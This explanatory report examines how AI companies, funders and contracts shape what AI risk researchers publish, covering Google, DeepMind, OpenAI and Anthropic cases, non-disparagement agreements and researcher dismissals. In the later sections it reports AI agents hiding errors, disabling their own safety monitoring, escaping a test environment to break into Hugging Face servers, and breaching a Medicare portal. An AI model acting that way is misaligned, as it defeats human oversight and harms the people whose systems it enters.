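# Political and institutional pressures on what AI risk researchers publish

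## What counts as pressure on publication, and how can it be detected?

Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI in September 2025. Wired's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* cites four unnamed people who said the company had become hesitant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. OpenAI responded that it had only expanded the scope of its economic research team.

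Cunningham's subject falls within AI risk research, which studies how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. The field ranges from technical safety, such as stopping a model from helping someone build a weapon, to effects on jobs and social life. Its researchers work at AI companies, outside testing organisations, government institutes, universities and grant-funded non-profits. Nearly all of them need something from an organisation that has a stake in their results.

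Scientists in the tech industry generally work under non-disclosure agreements and must get approval before they publish, according to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025). The papers that companies do release are widely cited. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and found that 1,527 papers from five companies had gathered about 120,000 citations, while 3,578 from six American universities had gathered 79,000.

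Third-party evaluators, organisations outside an AI company that test its models or review its safety claims, need access to models, documents and staff. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). A government institute can be just as dependent on companies for access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute. Academics need grants, and often data that only companies hold, such as user logs and incident reports. Strauss and colleagues note that partnerships that open such data typically give the company a say over publication. Grant-funded non-profits need their funders to renew their grants.

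### Four terms

An invented example shows how the main terms differ. Mara works at an AI company and finds that its chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write in poor English.

In *pre-publication review*, an employer, funder or government checks a manuscript before its authors may release it. For example, a company lawyer reads Mara's draft, confirms that it names no patients, and clears it in four days without changing her finding.

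*Suppression* means that someone other than the author blocks, delays or alters a finding. For example, a lawyer shows a draft to the head of marketing, who delays its publication until after a product launch.

*Self-censorship* means that an author drops, softens or never begins a piece of work because of the consequences they expect. For example, a researcher whose manager disliked her last paper may decide not to publish her next draft, even though nobody asked her to withhold it.

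A *chilling effect* occurs when a rule, threat or punishment makes people who were not its target hold back lawful or permitted speech. For example, the company dismisses Mara for passing the draft to a reporter, and Jonas responds by cancelling a talk that his manager had already approved. Jonas is also censoring himself, and the chilling effect is the cause. Whether OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026 had this effect on other staff is a question of fact.

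Under this definition, an act can count as suppression even if the person doing it had a good reason. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023) defines censorship more narrowly, as obstructing an idea "for reasons other than low scientific quality". That is closer to what most people object to, but applying it requires knowing the motive, which is usually what is in dispute.

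Self-censorship also needs a boundary, since scientists routinely tailor proposals to suit funders. In *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) studied American health researchers whose grants had come under attack in Congress in 2003. She counted researchers as self-censoring only if they attributed their silence to the controversy, which excluded anyone who had stopped studying sexuality for other reasons.

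### Where a finding can be lost

Mara's finding could have been lost well before the draft. Someone first has to ask whether poor English changes the advice, and asking such questions may not help anyone get promoted. Strauss and colleagues found no papers in their sample on addiction to chatbots or on the relationships users form with them, though families were already suing over both. The universities had not written any either, so protecting a product can't be the whole reason.

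Even if someone asks a research question, the study may never start. In Kempner's survey, 17% of the researchers who responded had dropped studies or chosen not to renew them because they or their administrators thought the work politically unviable.

Mara next needs logs of real conversations, but a company lawyer might prefer that nobody compile them, because a record of harm can become evidence in court. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, four Meta employees alleged to the US Congress that company lawyers had advised researchers against gathering sensitive data, including data on children using virtual-reality devices, and that Meta had deleted and edited evidence of harm. Meta replied that any such deletions would have been to protect the privacy of minors.

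A company may leave some results unwritten or unreleased because of what they show. This is called selective publication, and it is very hard to detect from outside. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of a paper by Facebook employees that reported a large fall in hate speech after the platform banned several key accounts. Facebook had struggled with hate speech since its founding, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no published Facebook study of a remedy that failed. They suspect the ban was the first remedy that worked rather than the first one Facebook tried, but they cannot check.

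A strict statistical standard can also hide a finding. The same authors note that Meta accepted a lenient threshold (p < 0.1) in a study of its products' benefits to well-being. In joint studies of the 2020 election, by contrast, a 2.6% drop in votes for Trump among people who left the platform had a p-value of 0.015 before correction for the number of tests and 0.076 after it, which made the result "not significant". Such corrections are good practice, but the authors object to applying the strict standard to harms and the loose one to benefits.

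Researchers under pressure may soften their wording. Of Kempner's respondents, 51% had removed "red flag" words from the titles and abstracts of later grant applications. One told her, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Most thought the changes were cosmetic, but a few said officials had advised changes in language so extensive that following the advice honestly would have meant doing a different project.

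Delay is itself harmful in a fast-moving field. If Mara's paper stays in review until a newer model has replaced the one she tested, the company can truthfully say that her results are out of date.

Redaction, the removal of passages or data from a document that is still published, is hard to judge. A person with knowledge of past dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that the details companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with those needed to assess a model's risk.

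Finally, a reviewer can block the paper outright. Most people picture this when they hear "suppression", and it is the loss most likely to leave evidence, in the form of a finished manuscript, a refusal and an author with a grievance. Losses earlier in the process leave much less evidence.

### Why self-censorship is hard to observe

When a researcher decides on her own not to publish a draft, there is no email ordering her to withhold it and no reviewer's signature. She also has reason to keep quiet about it afterwards, because she would have to admit that she was afraid or that she let something other than evidence shape her work.

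Of the 162 researchers caught up in the controversy, 82 completed Kempner's survey. Three people declined, saying they feared the data would be subpoenaed, which suggests that the true rate of self-censorship may be higher than she measured, though others were keen to talk. Everyone was recalling events from two or three years earlier, and Kempner could not check their answers against the public grants database because the words they had deleted were the obvious search terms.

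Her study is still striking, because the funder had defended every grant and no one had lost any money. But her respondents were the targets of the attack. She left open how the attack affected researchers who were never on the list, which is the chilling effect in the strict sense.

Interviews inside a company have the same problem. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) lists employee self-censorship among the obstacles to having outsiders check whether a company follows its own safety rules. But it also cites evidence that employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management.

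### What each kind of evidence can show

For the claim that somebody held back a particular finding, the available evidence ranks roughly as follows, strongest first.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | Who decided what, and when | The real motive; whatever the leaker left out |
| Named testimony | An insider's account that others can question | Grievance, or a view from one desk |
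| Anonymous testimony | That people inside make the allegation | Their position and their motives |
| Before-and-after comparisons | A change that follows a rule or event | What else changed at the same time |
| Surveys | How many people say they hold back, and on what | Which findings the field lost; those who did not reply |
| Publication counts | What a company or field released | What it did not release, and why |

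Surveys rank first instead if the question is how common pressure on publication is, because a leak is evidence only about its own case.

Documents are limited evidence of pressure because they can show that someone deleted a passage without showing why. In its answer in the Meta case, the company disputes the reason for any deletions.

Cunningham wrote in a farewell message that his team felt a tension between doing research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. The message became public through Wired's anonymous sources. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, which adds that he now works at the evaluator METR, also draws on the Wired report, so all three articles rely on the same sources.

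Anonymous claims become much more credible when the accused confirms part of them. Two unnamed people told Reuters in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports both companies' replies. Anthropic said that the description did not fit all its work and that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods, findings and publications, but that it keeps a right to review and sign off reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that reviewers may say when it has made large cuts. Anthropic has therefore confirmed part of the anonymous claim, namely that it has a sign-off right over reports by new firms.

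Survey figures depend heavily on the question. In one national survey of US faculty that Clark and colleagues cite, 91% thought it at least somewhat likely that they would hold back their views in print, at a meeting, in a talk or online. That probably includes a lot of ordinary tact. The 25% who were "very" or "extremely" likely to do so in academic publications are more worrying. Surveys can also show whether one side of a debate holds back more than the other. Among US psychology professors, those who believed that a taboo conclusion was true held back more than those who didn't, which would make the open debate look more settled than private opinion is.

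Publication counts are the easiest evidence to gather and to read too much into. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 AI safety papers at the conferences it covered in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. A field can grow that fast even if papers that would embarrass someone go unpublished. Low counts can also mislead. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a study of 317 AI start-ups valued at over a billion dollars, which found that more than half had never taken a leading part in a scientific paper or preprint. But the study left out blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies publish their research.

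Comparing company papers with university papers provides limited evidence of pressure. Strauss and colleagues found medical topics in about 0.6% of company papers and 1.5% of university papers, which is consistent with companies avoiding sensitive topics. However, persuasion, flattery and similar effects on behaviour appear in about 0.4% of papers from both groups. The counts rely on keywords in titles and abstracts, so they would also miss papers reworded to avoid notice.

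### Rival explanations

Before anyone calls an unpublished paper suppressed, they should rule out ordinary explanations, such as weak work. As Clark and colleagues warn, authors whose papers deserve rejection can sincerely believe that someone censored them. Reviewers who dislike a conclusion can also use real but minor flaws to justify rejecting it. One way to tell these cases apart is an audit in which reviewers receive proposals with identical methods but different conclusions. In an experiment that Clark and colleagues cite, ethics boards were more likely to reject a proposal to test for discrimination against white men than an otherwise identical one about women and minorities. The boards gave respectable reasons, such as small samples, but applied them unevenly. It is hard to see how an outsider could run such a test on a company's internal review.

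Ordinary trade secrecy keeps a lot of research unpublished. One researcher quoted by 许 observes that drug companies can patent what they publish, whereas AI companies often gain little by disclosure. Some findings also go unpublished because they are information hazards, meaning they are dangerous to spread. Shifting priorities can reduce publication too. Strauss and colleagues saw a particularly steep fall in Google DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024, which might reflect deliberate secrecy towards competitors, the laboratory's move from pure research to building the Gemini models, or both. A before-and-after comparison alone cannot separate these explanations.

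Checking whether the missing results are mostly unfavourable can help identify selective publication. A company that has lost interest in a topic, or that wants to protect its methods, should publish fewer reassuring and unfavourable results alike. If the reassuring results keep appearing and the unfavourable ones stop, selective publication becomes the better explanation. The test is weakest when a company says it withheld results because publishing them would be dangerous, since a finding that a model can help build a weapon is both alarming and risky to publish.

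In Cunningham's case, the sources allege this kind of lopsided pattern, while OpenAI describes a change of scope. OpenAI's research collaborations page lists outside economists who join the team part-time to lead their own work, so economic research there continues. Choosing between the two accounts would require comparing the studies the team finished, including their results, with those it released.

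## How do AI companies decide what their researchers may publish?

People from several departments at an AI company usually read a researcher's draft before anyone outside the company does. AI companies publish little about how this review works. The most detailed public account is a December 2020 Reuters story about Google by Dave and Dastin, who drew on internal webpages, correspondence and interviews.

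### Who signs off

Google already had a standard review for problems such as leaked trade secrets. In 2020 it added another for "sensitive topics", which three employees said began in June. It asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before taking up such a topic. The dozens of topics listed included facial analysis and software that sorts people by race, gender or political affiliation, but also the oil industry, China, insurance, self-driving cars, systems that recommend web content, and any study of bias in Google's own services. Google explained on an internal page that "seemingly inoffensive projects" were increasingly raising "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

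Each team checks a draft for different things. Suppose Mara, the invented researcher, hands in her draft on the chatbot's medical advice to people who write in poor English. Her manager wants to know whether the study is sound and was worth her time. The lawyer looks for trade secrets, patient data, and any sentence that could hurt the company in court, such as a remark that the chatbot may be breaking discrimination law. Communications staff consider how the press might report the study. Policy staff, who deal with governments, worry that a senator will read the abstract aloud at a hearing. If the draft includes prompts that reliably produce dangerous advice, a security team may want them removed.

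These are all reasons to cut something. Mara is the only person in the review chain whose job includes asking what the public loses when a sentence is cut, and she may well be the most junior. A finding can therefore be much weaker after review even if no reviewer wanted to hide it.

Reviewers can also step in at different points. A lawyer who objects before the study starts may prevent a draft from ever being written, while a senior manager who objects the week before publication has to reject a finished paper or ask for changes.

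A request to revise is harder to detect than a refusal, because the paper is usually still published and its readers can't tell that an earlier draft was different. In principle the author can argue, accept the changes, take her name off the paper or withdraw it. But arguing is slow, and one Google employee described a review in late 2020 as a "long-haul", with more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers. Researchers who have been through such a review have a reason to accept changes sooner next time, or to choose a less contentious topic.

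### What Google's reviewers changed

Dave and Dastin reported at least three cases in which Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light.

One paper was about the systems that choose what users see on services like YouTube, which Google owns. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from "the real challenges". The draft had mentioned YouTube and raised concerns that such systems can promote disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. A researcher later told the reviewers that the team had removed all references to Google products. In the published version, the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". It also does not credit the Google researchers, and Reuters could not find out why.

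In a paper on understanding foreign languages, the authors softened a reference to Google Translate's mistakes after company reviewers asked them to, according to one source. The published paper says in one sentence that the authors used Google Translate and in another that they had to "review and fix inaccurate translations", so a careful reader could still infer that Google Translate made the mistakes.

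The paper with the hundred emails found that AI models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. A person familiar with the matter said that a draft had described how this might infringe copyright or violate European privacy law. The authors removed the discussion of legal risks after company reviews, and Google published the rest.

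The edits to the recommendation paper did much more harm than those to the Harry Potter paper. The Harry Potter paper kept its result and lost only a legal opinion, presumably written by people who were not lawyers. A good outside reviewer might have questioned that opinion too, but Google also had a selfish reason to remove it, because a plaintiff could quote a Google paper suggesting that Google's methods break the law. The draft of the recommendation paper warned readers about a type of product that Google sells advertising on, and the final text gives nearly the opposite impression.

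The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper is the best known of those at Google, and the hardest to judge. Gebru, who led Google's 12-person AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell, had worked on a paper arguing that AI that mimics human language could disadvantage marginalised groups. By her account, Google ordered her not to publish it and fired her when she questioned the order. Google said it had accepted her resignation and sped it up. Jeff Dean, a senior vice president, objected that the paper dwelt on potential harms without discussing the work under way to reduce them. Reuters could not determine whether the paper had gone through the "sensitive topics" review.

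Google and Timnit Gebru agree that the company objected to her paper, but disagree about how she came to leave. Google's reason for objecting is also in doubt. Jeff Dean complained that the paper ignored known remedies. An ordinary peer reviewer might say the same, since that omission would make a paper incomplete, but so would a company that wanted a more flattering paper. One test is whether Google's reviewers ever asked researchers to add a discussion of harms to an enthusiastic paper. None of the edits that Reuters described did this, although reporters looking for interference would be less likely to hear about such edits.

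Mitchell told Reuters that if Google blocked suitable research on grounds "not in line with high-quality peer review", it had "a serious problem of censorship". Three other staff researchers shared her belief that Google was starting to interfere with crucial studies of harm. Google declined to comment for the story, but Dean had said earlier that month that the company supported AI ethics scholarship, was improving its review process because "too many checks and balances can become cumbersome", and had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year. The complaint, however, was about how reviewers had treated particular papers.

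### DeepMind's embargo

The 2020 disputes were mostly about Google's reputation, but by 2025 competition had become the larger concern. In 2017, Google researchers had published the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and OpenAI and others had built on it.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had made publishing harder. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, which they said were meant to protect the laboratory's lead. *DeepMind Tightens AI Research Publication Controls*, a short news summary, adds that some "strategic" papers, especially on generative AI, now had to wait six months. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* describes papers that DeepMind delayed or refused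 because they would reveal secrets about Gemini, its family of AI models. All three articles draw on the Financial Times story, so they count as one piece of evidence.

The embargo is fairly easy to defend. If DeepMind applies it to every strategic paper, flattering or not, then it slows science down without distorting it. The main loss is to people who would have used the methods. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the AI start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind now releasing something as important as AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, so readily. (Her company stands to gain from free research, but so do most scientists.)

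More worryingly, researchers said that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Such selective publication would show buyers and regulators only the comparisons that Gemini won.

But the same researchers said that DeepMind had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, though publishing it would presumably have helped Google. The Financial Times' source attributed this to a fear that the paper on ChatGPT would look like a hostile tit-for-tat. If that is right, reviewers were avoiding a public fight as well as bad publicity. Withholding the work harms the public in either case, because a flaw in ChatGPT affects its users no matter who finds it.

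DeepMind told the newspaper that it had always been committed to advancing AI research and that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security flaws, saying that it routinely publishes them after giving the affected company a chance to fix the flaws. The denial and the accusation can't both be right about the ChatGPT paper, and no published document shows which is.

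Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that DeepMind staff have since objected to the non-disparagement terms in their contracts. However, those terms limit what employees may say about the company in general.

### OpenAI's researchers and its lobbyists

Two former OpenAI employees have complained, under their own names, about limits on publishing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, joined in 2022 and quit in April 2024. That August, in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. He also said the company's "communications and lobbying wings" had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish.

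Kokotajlo gave no example of a blocked paper, but he said that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were left. A team that loses half its members will probably publish less even if reviewers approve everything it writes, so a drop in OpenAI's output on the subject would not by itself confirm his claim. OpenAI did not address the claim about publishing in its reply. It said it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk. It agreed that "rigorous debate" about risks was crucial and promised to keep engaging with governments and civil society.

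Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's leaders on how ready the company and the world were for AGI, left in October 2024 after more than six years. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that the company had become so prominent, and reviewed its outputs "from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. He thought some limits were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies, but he wrote that for him the constraints had "become too much".

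*OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) described Brundage as complaining that OpenAI had placed "increasingly restrictive limits" on what he could say. Brundage's own words are milder. He did not accuse anyone of suppressing a result, and he said he was also leaving because he wanted to be less biased and had done much of what he came to do. Meyer suggests he may also have left because newer and more senior hires had taken over parts of his job.

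Still, Brundage is a good witness. He knew the rules from both sides and defended them in principle, so his complaint is hard to attribute to a grudge or to ignorance of why companies review papers. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, commented on a draft of the post, which may have softened it. A year earlier, Meyer notes, Altman had berated Helen Toner, a member of OpenAI's board, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

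OpenAI's spokesperson answered that independent research would give Brundage "the opportunity to have an impact on a wider scale". The company also offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models. He had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or appear to. He expected to lose some inside knowledge of the most advanced systems, as people who leave in order to publish freely often do.

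Brundage's departure also changed who oversaw OpenAI's economists. They had until recently been part of his team, and they moved to the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Wired reported in December 2025, according to Gizmodo, that Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer and a veteran political operative. If so, the executive responsible for winning governments' support for OpenAI also had authority over the researchers studying whether its products put people out of work. This doesn't show that he misused that authority, but an economist whose findings could embarrass the company would know that he was her boss's boss.

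Tom Cunningham, who worked on that team until September 2025, complained in his farewell message of a tension between research and advocacy. According to Gizmodo, at least two employees quit over the conflict. Meanwhile, the team released a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

Besides saying that it had widened the team's scope, OpenAI told Wired through a spokesperson that the economists' analysis helps the public understand where disruption may arise and where benefits are emerging. Wired also described an internal message that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, sent after Cunningham left. Kwon argued that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that a company that puts AI into the world has to build solutions as well as publish research on problems. OpenAI has since set up an Economic Research Exchange, whose first group includes economists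 from Harvard, Chicago and Columbia. They pursue their own projects with the company's support. It will not be clear whether OpenAI would let them publish a result that hurt the company unless they produce one.

#### Five lines of study

The most specific allegation came in a New York Times essay of April 2026, Sun (2026), in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*. Multiple unnamed sources told her that Lehane and his team "appeared to deprioritize" projects that could produce unflattering results. She lists:

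- the environmental effects of AI
- the gender gap in ChatGPT use
- the gap between urban and rural users
- how ChatGPT guides users' decisions about careers
- long-run economic forecasts

An employee who had worked with Lehane said that whenever someone wrote a paper on a negative aspect of AI, Lehane refused to release anything "about a problem until we have a solution for it".

Lehane told Sun on the record that he wanted the economists on his team to do applied work that would "inform smart public-policy making" instead of "niche" academic research.

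Some retellings go further than Sun's reporting. In *AI Politics 13*, a newsletter commentary, Saunders wrote that Lehane "killed or sidelined" the five lines of work, and inferred that OpenAI had made long-run forecasts and kept them to itself. Sun reported neither. All employers choose which projects to pay for, and a project that a manager gives low priority may never have produced a finding to suppress. The employee's claim about written papers is a claim of suppression in the strict sense, but it comes from one anonymous person. Sun wrote in her newsletter post about the essay, jasmi.news' *notes on AI, labor, and China*, that she worked on it for two and a half months and interviewed more than 50 people, though most of those interviews were presumably about other things.

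Lehane's defence fits the long-run forecasts quite well, since even Saunders thinks it may be too early to forecast the long-run effects of such a young technology. It fits the other four badly. A county deciding whether to approve a data centre could use OpenAI's figures for water and electricity straight away. A study of who uses ChatGPT, or of what it tells teenagers about careers, seems to be the kind of applied work that informs public policy. And a preference for applied research doesn't explain why a finished paper about a problem should have to wait for a solution.

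The alleged rule has some merit, since a company that announces a harm without offering a remedy may cause alarm without helping anybody. But legislators, unions and outside economists might find a remedy sooner than OpenAI if they knew about the problem. In April 2026 OpenAI did release a policy paper of proposed solutions, including a 32-hour working week and a public wealth fund. Saunders objects that without the missing studies, outsiders can't tell whether the proposals address the actual problems. That seems to me a sound objection to the rule, whatever the truth about the five projects.

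### Motives

The table sorts these disputes by the motive that the evidence suggests, which is often not the one the company gave.

| Dispute | Likely motive | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Google, recommendation paper | Reputation | Internal correspondence and a draft |
| Google, Translate paper | Reputation | One anonymous source, plus the published text |
| Google, Harry Potter paper | Law | One anonymous source on the edits |
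| Google, Gebru's paper | Disputed: quality or reputation | Named people on both sides |
| DeepMind, six-month embargo | Competition | Anonymous scientists |
| DeepMind, weak results for Gemini | Reputation and competition | Anonymous scientists |
| DeepMind, ChatGPT's weaknesses | Avoiding a public quarrel | Anonymous; a person close to DeepMind denies it |
| OpenAI, AGI risk research | Reputation and lobbying | Kokotajlo, by name |
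| OpenAI, policy research | Unclear; many reviewers | Brundage, by name |
| OpenAI, economic research | Reputation and lobbying | Anonymous sources and Cunningham's message |
| OpenAI, five lines of study | Reputation and lobbying | Anonymous sources; Lehane disputes the motive |

Companies most readily admit to restricting publication for competitive reasons. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI sought control over what outside evaluators publish because they were worried about trade secrets. Companies deny restricting research to protect their reputations, and most of the evidence that they do comes from anonymous sources. The recommendation paper is an exception because a manager asked in writing for a positive tone, which makes it the strongest of these cases even though it is the oldest.

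In the disputes listed in the table, no company defended itself by saying that the finding was too dangerous to release. Danger is the best reason to withhold research, but it does not seem to have been the reason here. The sample is skewed, though, because decisions to withhold dangerous results rarely become disputes. Researchers who agree that a result could help someone make a weapon have no grievance to take to a reporter.

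### When companies publish bad news about themselves

All three companies have also published research that makes them look bad, and their defenders can fairly ask how that fits with the claim that the companies suppress research.

Anthropic has the best record of publishing unfavorable findings about AI. Sun describes a January 2026 paper in which the company reported that a small but growing share of users let its chatbot, Claude, make their most personal and consequential decisions, and often regret it later. One user told Claude, "You made me do stupid things." In another study, Anthropic's researchers found that junior engineers who relied on AI coding tools did not finish their tasks much faster and showed less understanding of their work when quizzed afterwards.

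Saunders points out that Anthropic has built its brand partly on publishing bad results, so candour may be good for business. That could explain the study of regret, because a company that presents itself as the responsible one gains something by worrying in public about its users. It's a less convincing explanation of the engineering study. Anthropic makes much of its money by selling coding agents to companies, and the study's findings, that work got little faster and junior staff learned less, are bad advertising for them. I would therefore count the engineering study as much better evidence of freedom to publish.

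In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models. The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) covered the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed under it, including cases of models hiding errors. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Later that month it described two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

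That admission is hard to reconcile with a company-wide rule against publishing problems before there are solutions. If Lehane did apply such a rule, it apparently did not bind the people who write the incident reports. The simplest explanation is that different parts of OpenAI review different kinds of work, and that technical failures are easier to publish than findings about jobs or the environment. One possible reason is that when an agent breaks into someone else's computer system, the victim may disclose it first, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can count how many women use ChatGPT.

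A company can also be candid about an incident only after the information would have been most useful. One of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Unfavourable publications show that these companies don't bury everything that embarrasses them, but they don't refute the claims made by Kokotajlo, Cunningham and Sun's sources, which are about particular subjects. Google, for example, let its researchers report in the Harry Potter paper that AI models leak private data, which was an embarrassing discovery, while its reviewers still had discussion of the legal risks removed.

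Outsiders don't know how many papers researchers submit for company approval. Twenty published papers with unfavourable findings would be much more reassuring if researchers had submitted 21 than if they had submitted 100. Without giving away any secrets, a company could report each year how many papers its staff submitted on each broad subject, how many it refused or held for more than six months, and on what grounds. These figures would still leave out projects that researchers dropped after an early conversation with the lawyers.

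## What happens to employees who speak or share without permission?

Manuscript review covers only papers, but safety researchers also talk to outside evaluators, write memos to directors, and may want to share opinions of their employer after they leave. AI companies control this speech through contracts and can dismiss employees who break them.

### What employees sign

Under a confidentiality agreement, Mara, the invented researcher, may not share confidential information such as unreleased results or details of how her company trains its models, and this duty usually continues after she leaves. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise a company, so it restricts opinions too. If Mara has signed one, she can break it by telling a conference that her old employer tests its chatbots badly, even if everything she cites is already public.

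Equity is much of the reason employees keep these promises. AI companies pay staff partly in shares or similar units, which vest (become the employee's own) in stages over several years. People who leave early normally lose whatever has not vested. Until 2024, OpenAI also required departing employees to sign an agreement before they could keep equity that had already vested.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who resigned that April, refused to sign. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI #8*, he wrote that OpenAI had asked him to sign papers with a non-disparagement clause, and that he understood he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he didn't. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more than the equity. Vox obtained the company's documents, including a separation letter that gave people 60 days to sign a release of claims if they wanted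 to keep their vested units.

The reporter Kelsey Piper, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, wrote that the agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. The equity at stake was probably worth millions of dollars. Even acknowledging the agreement would break it, so nobody could tell whether a former employee who said nothing critical was content or bound by contract. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), an online post, tried to get around this by collecting statements from former staff about whether they were free to criticise the company. People under the agreement could not say so, but a missing statement hinted that someone might be bound by it.

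OpenAI reversed course once the terms became public. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised. Vox paraphrased him as saying that he had not known about the threat to equity and that the company would stop making it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that the delay was "on me". But Vox had company documents signed by both men. Executives do sign papers they haven't read closely, so the signatures don't prove that either man knew. Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had only said it did not intend to enforce the old agreements, which is weaker than cancelling them. A former employee with millions at stake might well want the agreement cancelled.

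### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published a letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in full. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, whereas many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked companies to promise:

- not to make or enforce agreements against criticism over risk, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay
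- to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- to let staff raise concerns about risk in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of the companies to sign by name. He said he had nothing in particular to warn about but wanted employees to have the right to warn. The four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously.

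Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, agreed with the spirit of the letter but called the letter itself a serious error. He wrote that leaks from AI companies can be dangerous however good the leaker's intentions, and that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they personally thought fit. He also feared it would undermine an unwritten agreement that company leaders let staff worry about catastrophe in public as long as they kept secrets. A company that expects its safety staff to leak might tell them less, or hire fewer of them.

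The letter's signatories accepted that staff should first use an anonymous process wherever an adequate one existed, and should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, so "carte blanche" overstates what they asked for. But they did not say who would decide that a process had failed. In practice the employee would often decide, and may be wrong. If the employee had published a method for getting past a model's safeguards, nobody could take it back.

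Achiam would have protected only discussions of risk that contain no confidential material. That avoids the danger of leaks, but the confidential material is often the evidence of the risk. Without it, an employee can say only that she is worried, as many other people in the field do.

### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in the evaluator METR to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Both men studied monitorability, or how well people can catch a model's bad behaviour by reading its written reasoning. Jasmine Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

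On 1 September the news site The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning harder to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. That month its security staff called in the three researchers, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), drawing on the same report, adds that some of the researchers had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear.

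OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers on 1 October. A company spokesperson told CBS News that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The company also argued that its safety teams see internal insights that require deep trust (Riley, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*, 2026).

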